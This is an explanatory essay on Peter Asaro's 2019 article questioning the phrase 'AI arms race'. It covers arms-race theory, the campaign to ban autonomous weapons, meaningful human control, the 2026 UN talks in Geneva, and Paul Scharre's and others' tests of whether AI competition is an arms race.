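# Peter Asaro's "What Is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?"

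## What does Asaro's article argue, and what was it answering?

*What Is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019) is an article by the philosopher Peter Asaro about a phrase that became common in the late 2010s, when politicians, journalists and scholars were warning of an "AI arms race" or urging their countries to win one. Asaro objects that they mean different things by it. Some mean competition between national economies, some mean automated attacks on computer networks, and others mean weapons that contain artificial intelligence (AI). Asaro concludes that there is no single AI arms race, so no single policy could deal with it.

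Asaro is a professor at the New School in New York. His faculty profile, *Peter Asaro*, describes him as a philosopher of science, technology and media whose current research is on military robots and drones. He came to this subject through graduate work on early computing and neural networks, and then through robot ethics. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), he recalled that the most pressing question in robot ethics seemed to be whether to let robots kill people. Asaro, Noel Sharkey and others founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In 2012 they joined Human Rights Watch and other organisations to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a treaty against autonomous weapons. In the Carnegie Council interview *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), he describes these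 as weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision.

The article is the work of a campaigner as well as a philosopher. The New School's *SMS Faculty Member Peter Asaro Spring 2019 Highlights* (2019) lists it as forthcoming, along with a briefing on autonomous weapons for a party in the Japanese parliament and an information session at the Canadian parliament.

Asaro's article appears on pages 45 to 64 of volume 15, number 1-2, of *I/S: A Journal of Law and Policy for the Information Society*, a journal of Ohio State University's law college. It probably grew out of a symposium that the university held with the American Bar Association. In the contents of the journal's *Volume 15, Issue 1-2 (Spring 2019)*, James E. Baker's list of takeaways from that symposium comes directly after Asaro's article. The curriculum vitae of Rudesill (2019), an Ohio State law professor, dates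 the symposium to 23 and 24 March 2018 and lists a panel on AI and national security. By April 2018, Asaro was describing the article as forthcoming in the journal. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that Asaro spoke at the symposium.

### Arms races before AI

In international relations, the term "arms race" has a fairly specific meaning. The political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote the classic analysis three decades before the Federation of American Scientists' *End of the Arms Race* (1987) reprinted it. He defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive peacetime buildup of armaments by two states or coalitions whose purposes conflict or who fear each other. A country that buys tanks to replace worn-out ones is not in an arms race, however much it spends, because a rival's behaviour has to be part of the reason for the purchase.

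A pattern of action and reaction keeps such a race going. The political scientist Robert Farley, in *Arms Racing*, ties this to the security dilemma, in which whatever makes one state more secure makes its adversaries less secure. Even a missile shield, which may look harmless to the state that builds it, weakens the missiles a rival hoped would deter an attack, and so gives the rival a reason to build more. In the familiar, symmetrical kind of race, one side buys some number of a weapon and the other tries to get one more. Farley suspects that asymmetrical races, between states with different interests and means, are more common.

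The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is one of the two standard examples of an arms race, along with the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much stronger than its predecessors that it devalued every older battleship, including Britain's own. This gave Germany, which had been far behind, a chance to catch up, and in 1908 it raised its building rate to four large warships a year. Fear of losing the lead was widespread in British politics the following winter, and the government's 1909 programme totalled eight such ships. By 1912 Germany was shifting money back to its army. Both countries had spent enormous sums, and Britain still had the larger fleet.

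People argued about the term "arms race" before it was applied to AI. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other as its main adversary and followed the other's weapons programmes almost desperately. But Gray agreed with the strategist Albert Wohlstetter that calling this relationship an arms race misled people about as much as it informed them.

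The label matters partly because people expect arms races to lead to war. A 1979 study by Michael Wallace had found a strong link between arming and the escalation of disputes into war, but critics attacked both its index of arms races and its choice of disputes. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, reran the test with other measures and found that the link held regardless of the measure or set of disputes used. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that such a correlation doesn't show whether arming leads to war directly, indirectly or not at all. Calling something in AI an "arms race" raises the same expectation of war, whether or not it involves any arms.

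### How the phrase reached AI

At first, "AI arms race" mostly referred to weapons. The AI researchers who warned of a "global AI arms race" in a 2015 open letter were writing about autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, kept to that meaning in its *AI Arms Race Principle* (2017) and had a separate "Race Avoidance Principle" for companies racing each other to build the technology. But Geist (2016) had already used the phrase more broadly. Geist wanted AI researchers to help manage an arms race that extended well beyond autonomous weapons, because some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select or attack targets at all. An example would be a program that helps a navy find an enemy's missile submarines.

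Two events in 2017 widened the phrase much further. In July, China's State Council issued its Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Allenby (2018), a set of slides titled *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes a translation of the plan's passage on leadership, in which China is to lead the world in new AI trends, "serve economic and social development, and support national security", and raise the country's competitiveness. The passage puts the economy before security and does not mention weapons. Yet Allenby's slides on autonomous weapons include the plan, under the heading of Chinese leadership in AI, which is a small example of the slippage that bothered Asaro.

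The other event was a remark by the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in early September. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) gives the context. Putin called AI the future of all humankind, spoke of colossal opportunities and of threats that are hard to predict, and then added, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The passage doesn't mention weapons, and a listener could take "leader" to mean the country with the best laboratories, the richest companies, or the most capable army.

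The statement was widely quoted, usually in shortened form. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, opens with the statement's last few words and says that the view they express had become common in the world's capitals. By then more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, and China aimed to be the global leader by 2030.

Officials and analysts used the phrase for opposite purposes. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), both critics and proponents of military AI adopted it as a catchphrase. The researchers of 2015 wanted to prevent an arms race. Michael Griffin, then a US under secretary of defense, argued in 2018 for more American spending on AI and remarked that there might be an AI arms race but that "we're not yet in it"; his concern was that America had not joined the race. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*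 (Meserole, 2018) used the older theory to ask how AI might produce a new security dilemma, and suggested ways to soften it. Others still used the phrase to refer to weapons. Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race* reports that PAX, a Dutch nonprofit, found "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race", by which PAX meant automated turrets, drones and similar weapons.

### The argument

This account relies on *Why the world needs to regulate autonomous weapons, and soon*, a short summary of the article's argument that Asaro published in April 2018, just after a round of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Asaro was responding to some observers who had become more worried about an AI arms race than about autonomous weapons, and to others who said that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to ban artificial intelligence itself.

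If AI rivalry is seen as one big contest, a treaty on autonomous weapons can look too small to be worth the trouble, because it covers only a small part of it. Anyone who wants to stop that part can also seem to want to stop the whole contest. A campaign for a narrow ban therefore has an interest in showing that AI rivalry is not a single contest. That is a reason to read Asaro's argument closely, but it has no bearing on whether the argument is right.

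Asaro begins by observing that scholars and the media use "AI arms race" for "very different and even incompatible things", such as economic competition, automated cyberwarfare and the embedding of AI in weapons. Asaro concludes that it therefore doesn't make sense to talk about an AI arms race as one phenomenon that calls for one policy.

The inference depends on the word "incompatible", because difference alone would not rule out a single policy. Smoke, sewage and noise are very different kinds of pollution, yet one environmental agency with one rule (the polluter pays) can handle much of the problem. A single policy breaks down only if a measure that helps with one problem does harm in another or cannot work there at all. So the test for Asaro's three uses is whether they call for conflicting measures.

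Asaro accepts that arms races can happen and that they could involve AI. *Why the world needs to regulate autonomous weapons, and soon* (2018), as printed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns in its subheading of "destabilizing global arms races" if one country fields machines that target and kill people on their own. In the Future of Life Institute podcast that July, Asaro called autonomous weapons "ready made for arms races". In the later Carnegie Council interview, he explains how one would start. A state sees its neighbour developing such weapons, fears being left behind, and builds its own. This wastes money, and Asaro thinks it is also unusually unstable. Rivals can coexist when they know roughly what their own and each other's weapons can do, but with autonomous weapons neither side would be sure even of its own. Asaro's objection, then, is to describing a single AI arms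 race, and to using the word "arms" for things that are not arms.

### The three uses compared

The following comparison is an illustration and not Asaro's own.

Economic competition is mostly between companies seeking customers and skilled staff. Governments support them with research money and sometimes lighter rules. One side's gain is only partly the other's loss. If a Chinese firm writes the best program for reading X-rays, American firms lose sales, but American hospitals can buy the program, American engineers can learn from it, and patients in both countries are better off. Ordinary industrial policies fit this kind of competition, such as education, research funding, competition law and product safety rules. An agreement between the two sides to hold back would be close to a cartel.

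However, income can buy military power, so a government that expects a war may care more about its share of the gains than about the total. The more hostile two states are, the less their economic competition looks like ordinary trade.

In automated cyberwarfare, the competitors are intelligence agencies, military units and criminal groups, while the companies that run the networks do most of the defending. They compete to find software flaws first, either to break in or to fix them. A successful break-in harms the victim, but a repair to widely used software protects everyone who runs it, including the rival. Traditional arms control is hard to apply because code is easy to copy and hide, and inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles. It is also not always clear who attacked. In the Carnegie Council interview, Asaro pointed out that one country can make an attack look like another's,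 and that the forensic work to identify the attacker takes time. Better defences, quick reporting of flaws and agreements not to attack hospitals seem more promising than limits on numbers. Writers still use the older model of an arms race. For example, Sablak (2025), in *Where Does the Cyber Arms Race Lead*, an article for the US Army, traces the cyber arms race back to the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949.

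In the race to put AI in weapons, armed forces compete for an advantage in battle. In 2020, Asaro put the United States in the lead, with China, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Turkey close behind. One side's gain is very nearly the other's loss, because a weapon is valuable for what it can do to an opponent. If both sides build these weapons, both may end up less safe. Arms control is meant for this situation, and Asaro proposes a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision.

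Some invented numbers illustrate the conflict between the first case and the last. Two states, A and B, can each go ahead with AI or hold back. Each pair of numbers gives A's result, then B's, relative to both holding back.

| What the states do | Economic competition | AI in weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A goes ahead | +2, +1 | +2, −3 |
| Both go ahead | +3, +3 | −1, −1 |

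In both columns A does better by going ahead, whatever B does. If B holds back, going ahead gives A +2 instead of 0. If B goes ahead, A gets +3 instead of +1 in the economic case, and −1 instead of −3 in the military one. The same is true for B. An observer would therefore see two states pressing forward and watching each other in both cases, and might well call both a race. But in the economic case both states get the best result in the table, and a pact to stop would leave each worse off by 3. In the military case both do worse than if they had both held back, so a pact would leave each better off by 1. Offensive cyber operations resemble the military case, with the added difficulty that neither state can tell whether the other has kept its word.

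So "stop racing" is good advice in one column and bad advice in the other, which makes the two "incompatible" in a fairly strict sense. Confusing them also does practical harm. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how the arms race narrative has become a central argument for limiting AI regulation in the United States. A rule on software that screens job applicants, for example, belongs in the economic column, but someone who puts it in the military column will see it as unilateral disarmament.

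The comparison makes Asaro's distinctions look clearer than they are in practice, because it separates three things that governments combine. China's plan mentions the economy and national security together. The same engineers and computer chips can serve a hospital, a hacking unit and a missile, so a government that restricts the sale of advanced chips to a rival affects all three. Slowing the rival's missiles may improve security, whereas slowing its X-ray software mostly gives up trade. The three uses therefore need separate assessments even when one policy affects them all.

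According to the summary of Asaro's article, the UN talks are only partially related to the wider issues of an AI arms race, but a norm from those talks, such as meaningful human control over the use of conventional weapons, could also help in cyberwarfare and AI ethics. Such a norm concerns whether and how people delegate the authority to attack to an automated process, not how sophisticated the technology is or which country leads in it.

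## How does the article bear on the debate over autonomous weapons?

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Government experts had met there twice by April 2018, and some observers had dismissed the talks. Asaro replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that these observers were missing the significance of what had already happened.

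Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons had practical reasons to object when talk of an AI arms race drew attention away from the talks in Geneva. Diplomats already spent little time on these weapons. In the Future of Life Institute podcast of July 2018, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counted five meetings in four years, none longer than a week. Only 26 countries then supported a ban. To win over the rest, campaigners had to make a treaty look achievable, and a treaty on one class of weapon is much easier to imagine than a settlement of the whole AI rivalry.

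The mistaken idea that the Campaign wanted to "ban artificial intelligence" was probably more damaging, since few governments would give up a technology they hoped would make them richer. The Campaign wanted to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. In the 2020 Carnegie Council interview, Asaro set aside even some systems that arguably fit that description, such as missile defences, because they fire at missiles and not at people.

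Such a narrow ban has a precedent. In the 1990s a CCW protocol prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely. Bonnie Docherty, a Human Rights Watch researcher, explained in the Future of Life Institute podcast that supporters of that ban had also feared an arms race and wanted to protect peaceful uses of the technology. In her view the ban hasn't held back civilian lasers at all. The parallel is imperfect because a blinding laser is a distinct device, while the software that lets a drone pick out a target may differ very little from the software that lets it film a cyclist. Asaro avoids this difficulty by defining the problem without reference to the technology.

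### Who decides to attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross uses the term "critical functions" for selecting a target and attacking it. Asaro is concerned about what happens to human responsibility and dignity when people delegate these functions to an automated process.

In the opening of the 2015 open letter signed by AI and robotics researchers, autonomous weapons include armed quadcopters that search for people meeting set criteria, but not cruise missiles or drones whose human pilots choose every target (reprinted in EDGE3 Technologies' *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers*, 2015).

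Suppose a soldier watching video from the drone sees a truck on a road, decides that it is carrying ammunition and presses the button to attack. Both critical functions stay with the soldier, even if software flies the drone and keeps the camera steady. If the software flags the truck as a likely target, but the soldier has the pictures and the time to check it and can refuse, a person is still exercising judgement. If the software flags fifty trucks an hour and the soldier approves them all after a few seconds each, the soldier formally authorises every attack, but the software in effect selects the targets. Finally, if the soldier only sends the drone out with instructions to destroy any truck of a certain shape within ten kilometres, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

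Campaigners want a norm of "meaningful human control" that would rule out the last arrangement and, if states read it strictly, the fifty trucks an hour. The word "meaningful" is meant to cover the second case, because a rule that only required a human to press a button would allow it.

These verdicts don't depend on how advanced the technology is. If the drone in the last case had only a crude heat sensor and fired at any warm engine, it would contain hardly any AI but still be an autonomous weapon. In the Carnegie Council interview, Asaro describes a gun that doesn't fire when someone points it at a civilian and pulls the trigger. The gun might need very advanced AI, but he has no objection to it because a person still decides when to shoot. A ban on AI in weapons would prohibit this gun but not the crude drone.

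The United States argued at the CCW in 2018 that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties. Asaro gives two answers. First, when precision bombs cut the cost of hitting a target about tenfold, the American military's target lists grew tenfold, so fewer deaths per target may not mean fewer deaths overall. This is a fair warning, but it applies to any accurate weapon, including those that people control. Second, if software gets better at telling soldiers from civilians, armies can build it into weapons that a person still supervises. This answer supports the norm more directly, but supervision becomes impossible when jamming cuts the radio link between the soldier and the drone. The army then has to choose between letting the drone act on its own and giving up the attack.

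States also risk agreeing on the phrase but not on what it covers. Wareham said in 2018 that some governments defined human control so broadly that good programming or a legal review of the weapon before its use would be enough. By that definition, even the drone with a ten-kilometre hunting ground is under human control.

Asaro's summary doesn't explain how such a norm would help in cyberwarfare, but the reason is easy to infer. A program that detects a break-in and automatically strikes back at the apparent source works much like the drone that hunts trucks, and it may strike the wrong country because attackers can disguise their location. Asaro was more explicit about AI ethics in 2020, arguing that people who cannot agree that machines shouldn't decide who lives or dies will struggle to set limits on algorithms that decide who gets a job, a home or a school place.

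In both areas, the help would come through example rather than law. Wareham said in 2018 that the Campaign was concerned with weapons that kill people physically and was "not about cyber, per se".

### The arms-race argument for a ban

The 2015 letter instead argued that states should agree to ban autonomous weapons before an arms race began. As *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes it, the signatories thought the key question for humanity was "whether to start a global AI arms race" or prevent one. They expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years, and a global arms race to be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with them. By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed, according to the Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots.

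The argument holds only if the arms race would do harm. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) argues that arms races make disputes between rivals more likely, and make those disputes more likely to escalate. That claim depends on the link between arming and war, whose cause scholars had been debating since the 1970s.

Asaro supported the letter. In the week after its release, he called for an international agreement in a Scientific American essay, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, but he did not base his case on an arms race. In an excerpt from the essay in Afflictor's blog post *Autonomous Weapons Could Also Initiate Or Escalate Armed Conflicts Automatically*, he describes several threats that "taken together, make a ban necessary", starting with whether software can tell civilians from combatants. In the 2020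 interview, he again gives a long list of concerns. Arms races appear between accidental wars and the danger to nuclear deterrence, and the list ends with the moral objection to letting machines kill.

Others close to Asaro gave the arms race more prominence. Frank Sauer, a member of Asaro's International Committee for Robot Arms Control, opens a case for a ban in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016) with the letter's warning of an "impending" arms race in military AI.

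Geist replied to the letter in 2016 with a call to manage the arms race. Geist thought it was too late to prevent the race because it had already begun, and that a ban on autonomous weapons would leave out much of it, such as submarine-hunting software.

Asaro's distinction answers the objection about breadth well. The letter's signatories wrote "global AI arms race" but described a race in autonomous weapons, and a ban on those weapons doesn't fail because it leaves other military software alone, just as the ban on chemical weapons didn't fail because armies kept their tanks. But Asaro's correction weakens the campaign's rhetoric. Part of the letter's appeal was the size of its claim, and a campaigner who accepts the correction can only promise to prevent an arms race in one class of weapon.

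The distinction doesn't help with timing. By 2017, Toby Walsh, the AI professor who led the work on the letter, had come to agree with Geist about the facts. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Arms Race Principle*, he said that militaries were already in an arms race and would be fielding "stupid AI" that couldn't distinguish combatants from civilians. But he drew the opposite conclusion from Geist and kept pressing for a ban.

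An arms race that has already started is not in itself a reason to give up on a ban, since states banned landmines long after armies had laid millions of them. But the Campaign had said that timing was crucial, and Docherty argued in 2018 that countries rarely give up a technology they have, and that once these weapons exist "it's too late". Activists cited in the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet widely. If Docherty was right, the best moment for a ban has probably passed.

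A rule requiring human control would not prohibit the same things as a rule against arms races. In 2018 China endorsed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. Such a ban would keep people in charge of attacks, at least while states obeyed it, but it would let every state keep stockpiling the weapons in case one of them stopped obeying.

In the Carnegie Council interview, Asaro worries about underwater vehicles that could follow missile submarines for years and destroy them on command, which would threaten the weapons a nuclear power relies on to retaliate. If an admiral picked the submarine and gave the order, a person would have performed both critical functions, and the weapon would pass the test of human control. The other side would still have just as much reason to fear for its submarines and to build something in response.

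On balance, the distinction defends the ban against the complaint that it is too small to matter, but weakens the arms-race argument for it. Preventing an arms race becomes a partial and uncertain benefit, and the case for the ban rests mainly on the objection to delegating the decision to kill. This does little harm to Asaro's case, because he had never relied on the arms race alone, but it does more to the letter's, because its signatories had put the arms race first.

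### What states argue at the UN

Support for some kind of action is broad. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly adopts resolutions by vote, but they don't bind anyone to disarm. The CCW can produce binding protocols, but its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol.

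The CCW made some progress two months before its 2026 review conference. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as a first step towards possible treaty talks. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the experts' report from that September as heavily watered down. He works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and writes as a disappointed supporter of one.

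The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on rules to stop or limit machines killing without human control or accountability. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. On the last scheduled day, Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments, and the talks continued into the night, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

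Løvold describes how the draft changed that night. A proposal to negotiate a "framework protocol" became a proposal for a protocol, and then for an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to them. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, records that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked the conference for such prohibitions and restrictions.

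On 21 November the member states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left open whether it will be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though she granted that people could see the glass as half empty. One diplomat pointed out that a protocol is still possible. The result is still thin, because Wareham had hoped in 2018 that states would agree to negotiate that year and finish a treaty the next, and eight years later they have not agreed to negotiate.

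In public, supporters of a treaty argued mainly from human control and the laws of war. The seven countries' proposal was about control and accountability, and Guterres told delegates that even war has limits. Opponents also argued from law. The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In the news agencies' reports of the conference, no government cites an arms race to support its case, though delegates may have spoken differently in private. On this evidence, the debate in Geneva is closer to Asaro's framing than to the letter's.

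Rivalry may still have been present. The Associated Press attributes Russian and American resistance to their wish for more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. States would behave this way if each expected to do better by developing them whatever the others did, even if none of them ever mentioned an arms race.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. Willing states did this with landmines and cluster munitions, and Asaro raised the possibility in 2020. A treaty without the main weapons developers looks like a weak way to stop an arms race, because its members would give up weapons that their rivals went on building. It could still help establish that a person must decide on each attack. Docherty argues that the stigma created by earlier bans influenced even countries outside the treaties, but Asaro called it an open question whether a treaty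 without the United States, Russia and China would really regulate the technology. He hoped they would join out of self-interest, since cheap swarms of small robots would help weaker states against aircraft carriers and fighter jets. In November 2026, neither Russia nor the United States acted as if it saw joining as in its interest.

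## Does competition in AI meet the definition of an arms race?

Asaro complains that people use "AI arms race" to mean several things. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre instead starts with a definition of an arms race and then checks whether competition in AI fits it. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, and now works at the think tank CNAS.

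### Scharre's spending test

Scharre borrows a definition from Michael Wallace's 1979 study of arms races and war. Wallace defined an arms race as two or more countries increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. The countries also had to be of roughly comparable strength, with foreign and defence policies that depended heavily on each other. By Wallace's figures, military budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grew by more than 10 per cent and sometimes by 20 to 25. Huntington's older definition has no such threshold. Scharre acknowledges that scholars disagree about the numbers, but says they commonly look for unusually rapid growth in spending or forces.

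By this definition, a country that modernises its army with a rival in mind isn't in an arms race if it keeps to its usual pace. Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions on rivalry and comparable strength, but they don't meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government, a research service, found $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or about 0.7 per cent of more than $700 billion. Scharre calls such estimates crude, because AI is part of many systems and nobody can count it the way they count ships. Private companies invested far more, but mostly not in weapons, so including their money would raise the total but make "arms" a less accurate description of the spending.

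Scharre's 0.7 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with Wallace's threshold, though, because Wallace measured how fast total spending grew, while Scharre gives the size of one small part of it in one year. If the Pentagon had doubled its spending on AI research the next year, its whole budget would have grown by only about 0.7 per cent. To push total growth past 10 per cent, AI alone would have needed an extra $70 billion, or 14 times what it was getting. Scharre is therefore right by Wallace's definition, but that definition would exclude a rapid build-up of any cheap weapon, or of one that a government financed by cutting others.

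Scharre also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. It has uses across the whole economy, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. He compares it to the industrial revolution. In 1790 Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900 Europe's share was 62 per cent and China's was 6 per cent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. Scharre expects the civilian uses of AI to matter more in the long run than the military ones. That is a good reason not to call the competition an arms race, but it is hardly reassuring, since a government persuaded by this history might fear losing the economic contest more than falling behind in any particular weapon.

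In October 2025, Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI took up about 1 per cent of the American defence budget, which was "not even a priority", let alone an arms race. This estimate also came from Bloomberg's work, which was by then a couple of years old. Scharre prefers the term "adoption competition". He expects the American and Chinese armed forces to have access to roughly the same AI, so the advantage will go to whichever learns to use it better. An American laboratory might be six to twelve months ahead of a Chinese one, but the US military gains nothing from that lead if it is five or ten years behind the laboratories.

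### Drones and the case for the label

American plans have grown since then. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that the Pentagon wants to increase its autonomous weapons from thousands to millions. Its fiscal 2027 budget request includes $53.6 billion for a programme called Drone Dominance, and in October 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion more as a one-time investment in autonomous and robotic systems. That month he also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the command.

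Whether this overturns Scharre's estimate depends on what counts as AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the administration's request for the activities in that bill at $1.07 trillion. The drone programme comes to about 5 per cent of that, although the two figures may not cover the same accounts. But the programme includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack, and a drone with a human pilot may contain little AI. The $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" is closer to what Scharre had in mind, and is 0.4 per cent of the request.

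Congress may not provide all of this money. In July, Lackey (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that leading Republicans on the spending committees had cast doubt on the special budget bill from which the administration hoped to get $350 billion for defence. Hegseth's extra $50 billion would also need such a bill. Lackey also complained that an $87.6 billion emergency request contained no dedicated money for the AI software the president had just ordered the government to adopt. His company sells such software, but the gap fits Scharre's remark that defence leaders talk about AI more than they pay for it.

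Wallace measured total spending. The Senate committee describes its proposal as the largest annual defence appropriation in American history after inflation, but notes that it is only 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average. AI is at most a small part of why the budget is growing. The committee's reasons include China and Russia, but also Iran, North Korea and stocks of munitions that ran low during military operations in 2026.

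The number of weapons is a better argument for the label. Going from thousands to millions would be abnormally fast growth, and Scharre himself accepts growth in forces as a sign of an arms race. But rivals must also be responding to one another. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that the United States and China are both increasing their investment in AI exponentially because AI could greatly amplify a state's power. That suggests rivalry, but investing in AI is not the same as stockpiling drones. The Pentagon may be starting an arms race in drones. If China builds up in response, the term will fit in one of Asaro's three uses, but still not in the other two.

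Other writers apply the term "arms race" to the whole competition. Crispin Rovere's 2020 article in *The National Interest* is titled *Explained: The Artificial Intelligence Race is an Arms Race*. Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, likens the contest between the United States and China to the Cold War races for nuclear weapons and for space, because it is similarly urgent, wide-ranging and important for humanity's future. Drexel may be right about all three without AI competition being an arms race, because the space race was also urgent and its most famous achievement, the Moon landing, was not a weapon.

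### Dangers without an arms race

Scharre sees military competition in AI as a security dilemma that can leave both sides worse off, even without unusual spending, if their actions together make war itself worse. In the First World War, for example, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much.

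Speed could have a similar effect. If one army lets machines make more of its decisions so that it can react faster, its opponent may feel forced to do the same, until events move too quickly for anyone to control. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how America would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that decided badly but faster. Automated trading has already caused sudden crashes on stock markets. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading, but no regulator can halt a war in this way.

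Scharre does call this problem an "arms race in speed". He means it as biologists do when they describe predators and prey that keep evolving against each other without either getting ahead. His article, which sets out to debunk the AI arms race, is a good example of Asaro's point because it uses "arms race" in two senses, one that he rejects for AI and one that he finds useful.

Scharre also fears that armed forces will skip tests to field AI before their rivals do. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors, and that airflow later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The example shows that rushed testing can be deadly, but it is weaker evidence that rivalry would make armed forces careless, because the programme's manager blamed a funding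 deadline, not a foreign competitor.

Scharre advises governments to invest in testing and to stop claiming that there is an "AI arms race", since this may encourage other states to take shortcuts. The researcher Heather Roff had made a related argument in 2019. Mecklin, in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, quotes her view that technological competition across whole economies "is not really an arms race", and that describing it in military terms could lead to policies that escalate rivalry and make conflict more likely. In the same issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the cyberspace scholar Chris Demchak also rejected the label, but worried that a dominant China might threaten free expression and democratic self-government around the world.

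### What governments write about AI

*Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, by the German researchers Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, summarises a 2025 study they wrote with Daniel Lambach. The study looked for signs of an arms race in 34 government strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. It examined four features: what the competitors stand to gain or lose, who takes part, what motivates them, and what they take AI to be.

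In a pure arms race, one side's gain is the other's loss. The researchers found that all three governments wavered between this view and the idea that everyone can gain. American officials emphasized leadership and relative advantage more, while the EU wrote more often about cooperation and fair competition. The participants were also more varied than in an arms race, where each state acts as a unit. China's plans tied ministries and provinces to leading companies, while the United States praised a free-market "ecosystem" of firms and laboratories. The researchers add, however, that the American state and industry have drawn closer since 2025.

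The three governments wanted prosperity and status as well as security. One Chinese document mentioned weapons called "killer bees", but all three governments mostly treated AI as a key technology for the economy and society. They also deliberately left the meaning of "AI" open. This vagueness may help explain how the phrase "AI arms race" came to cover so much, because an official who never says whether "AI" means a missile or a medical program can claim to be winning the race with either.

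Schmid and her co-authors propose the term "geopolitical innovation race" instead, for a race in which networks of firms, states and research institutions compete for technological supremacy while also cooperating. They think "innovation race", an established term in economics, is too narrow because it leaves out the rivalry between states. They argue that the metaphor of a race hardens geopolitical rivalry, but they keep the word "race" in their own term, a drawback they partly admit.

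They cite Asaro for the criticism that talk of an arms race reduces states to seekers of security in a purely competitive world. In his own summary, Asaro's main criticism is instead that the phrase has too many meanings. The two criticisms are compatible, because if governments have several motives, people who assume they have only one will misread them, and people who pick different motives will misunderstand each other.

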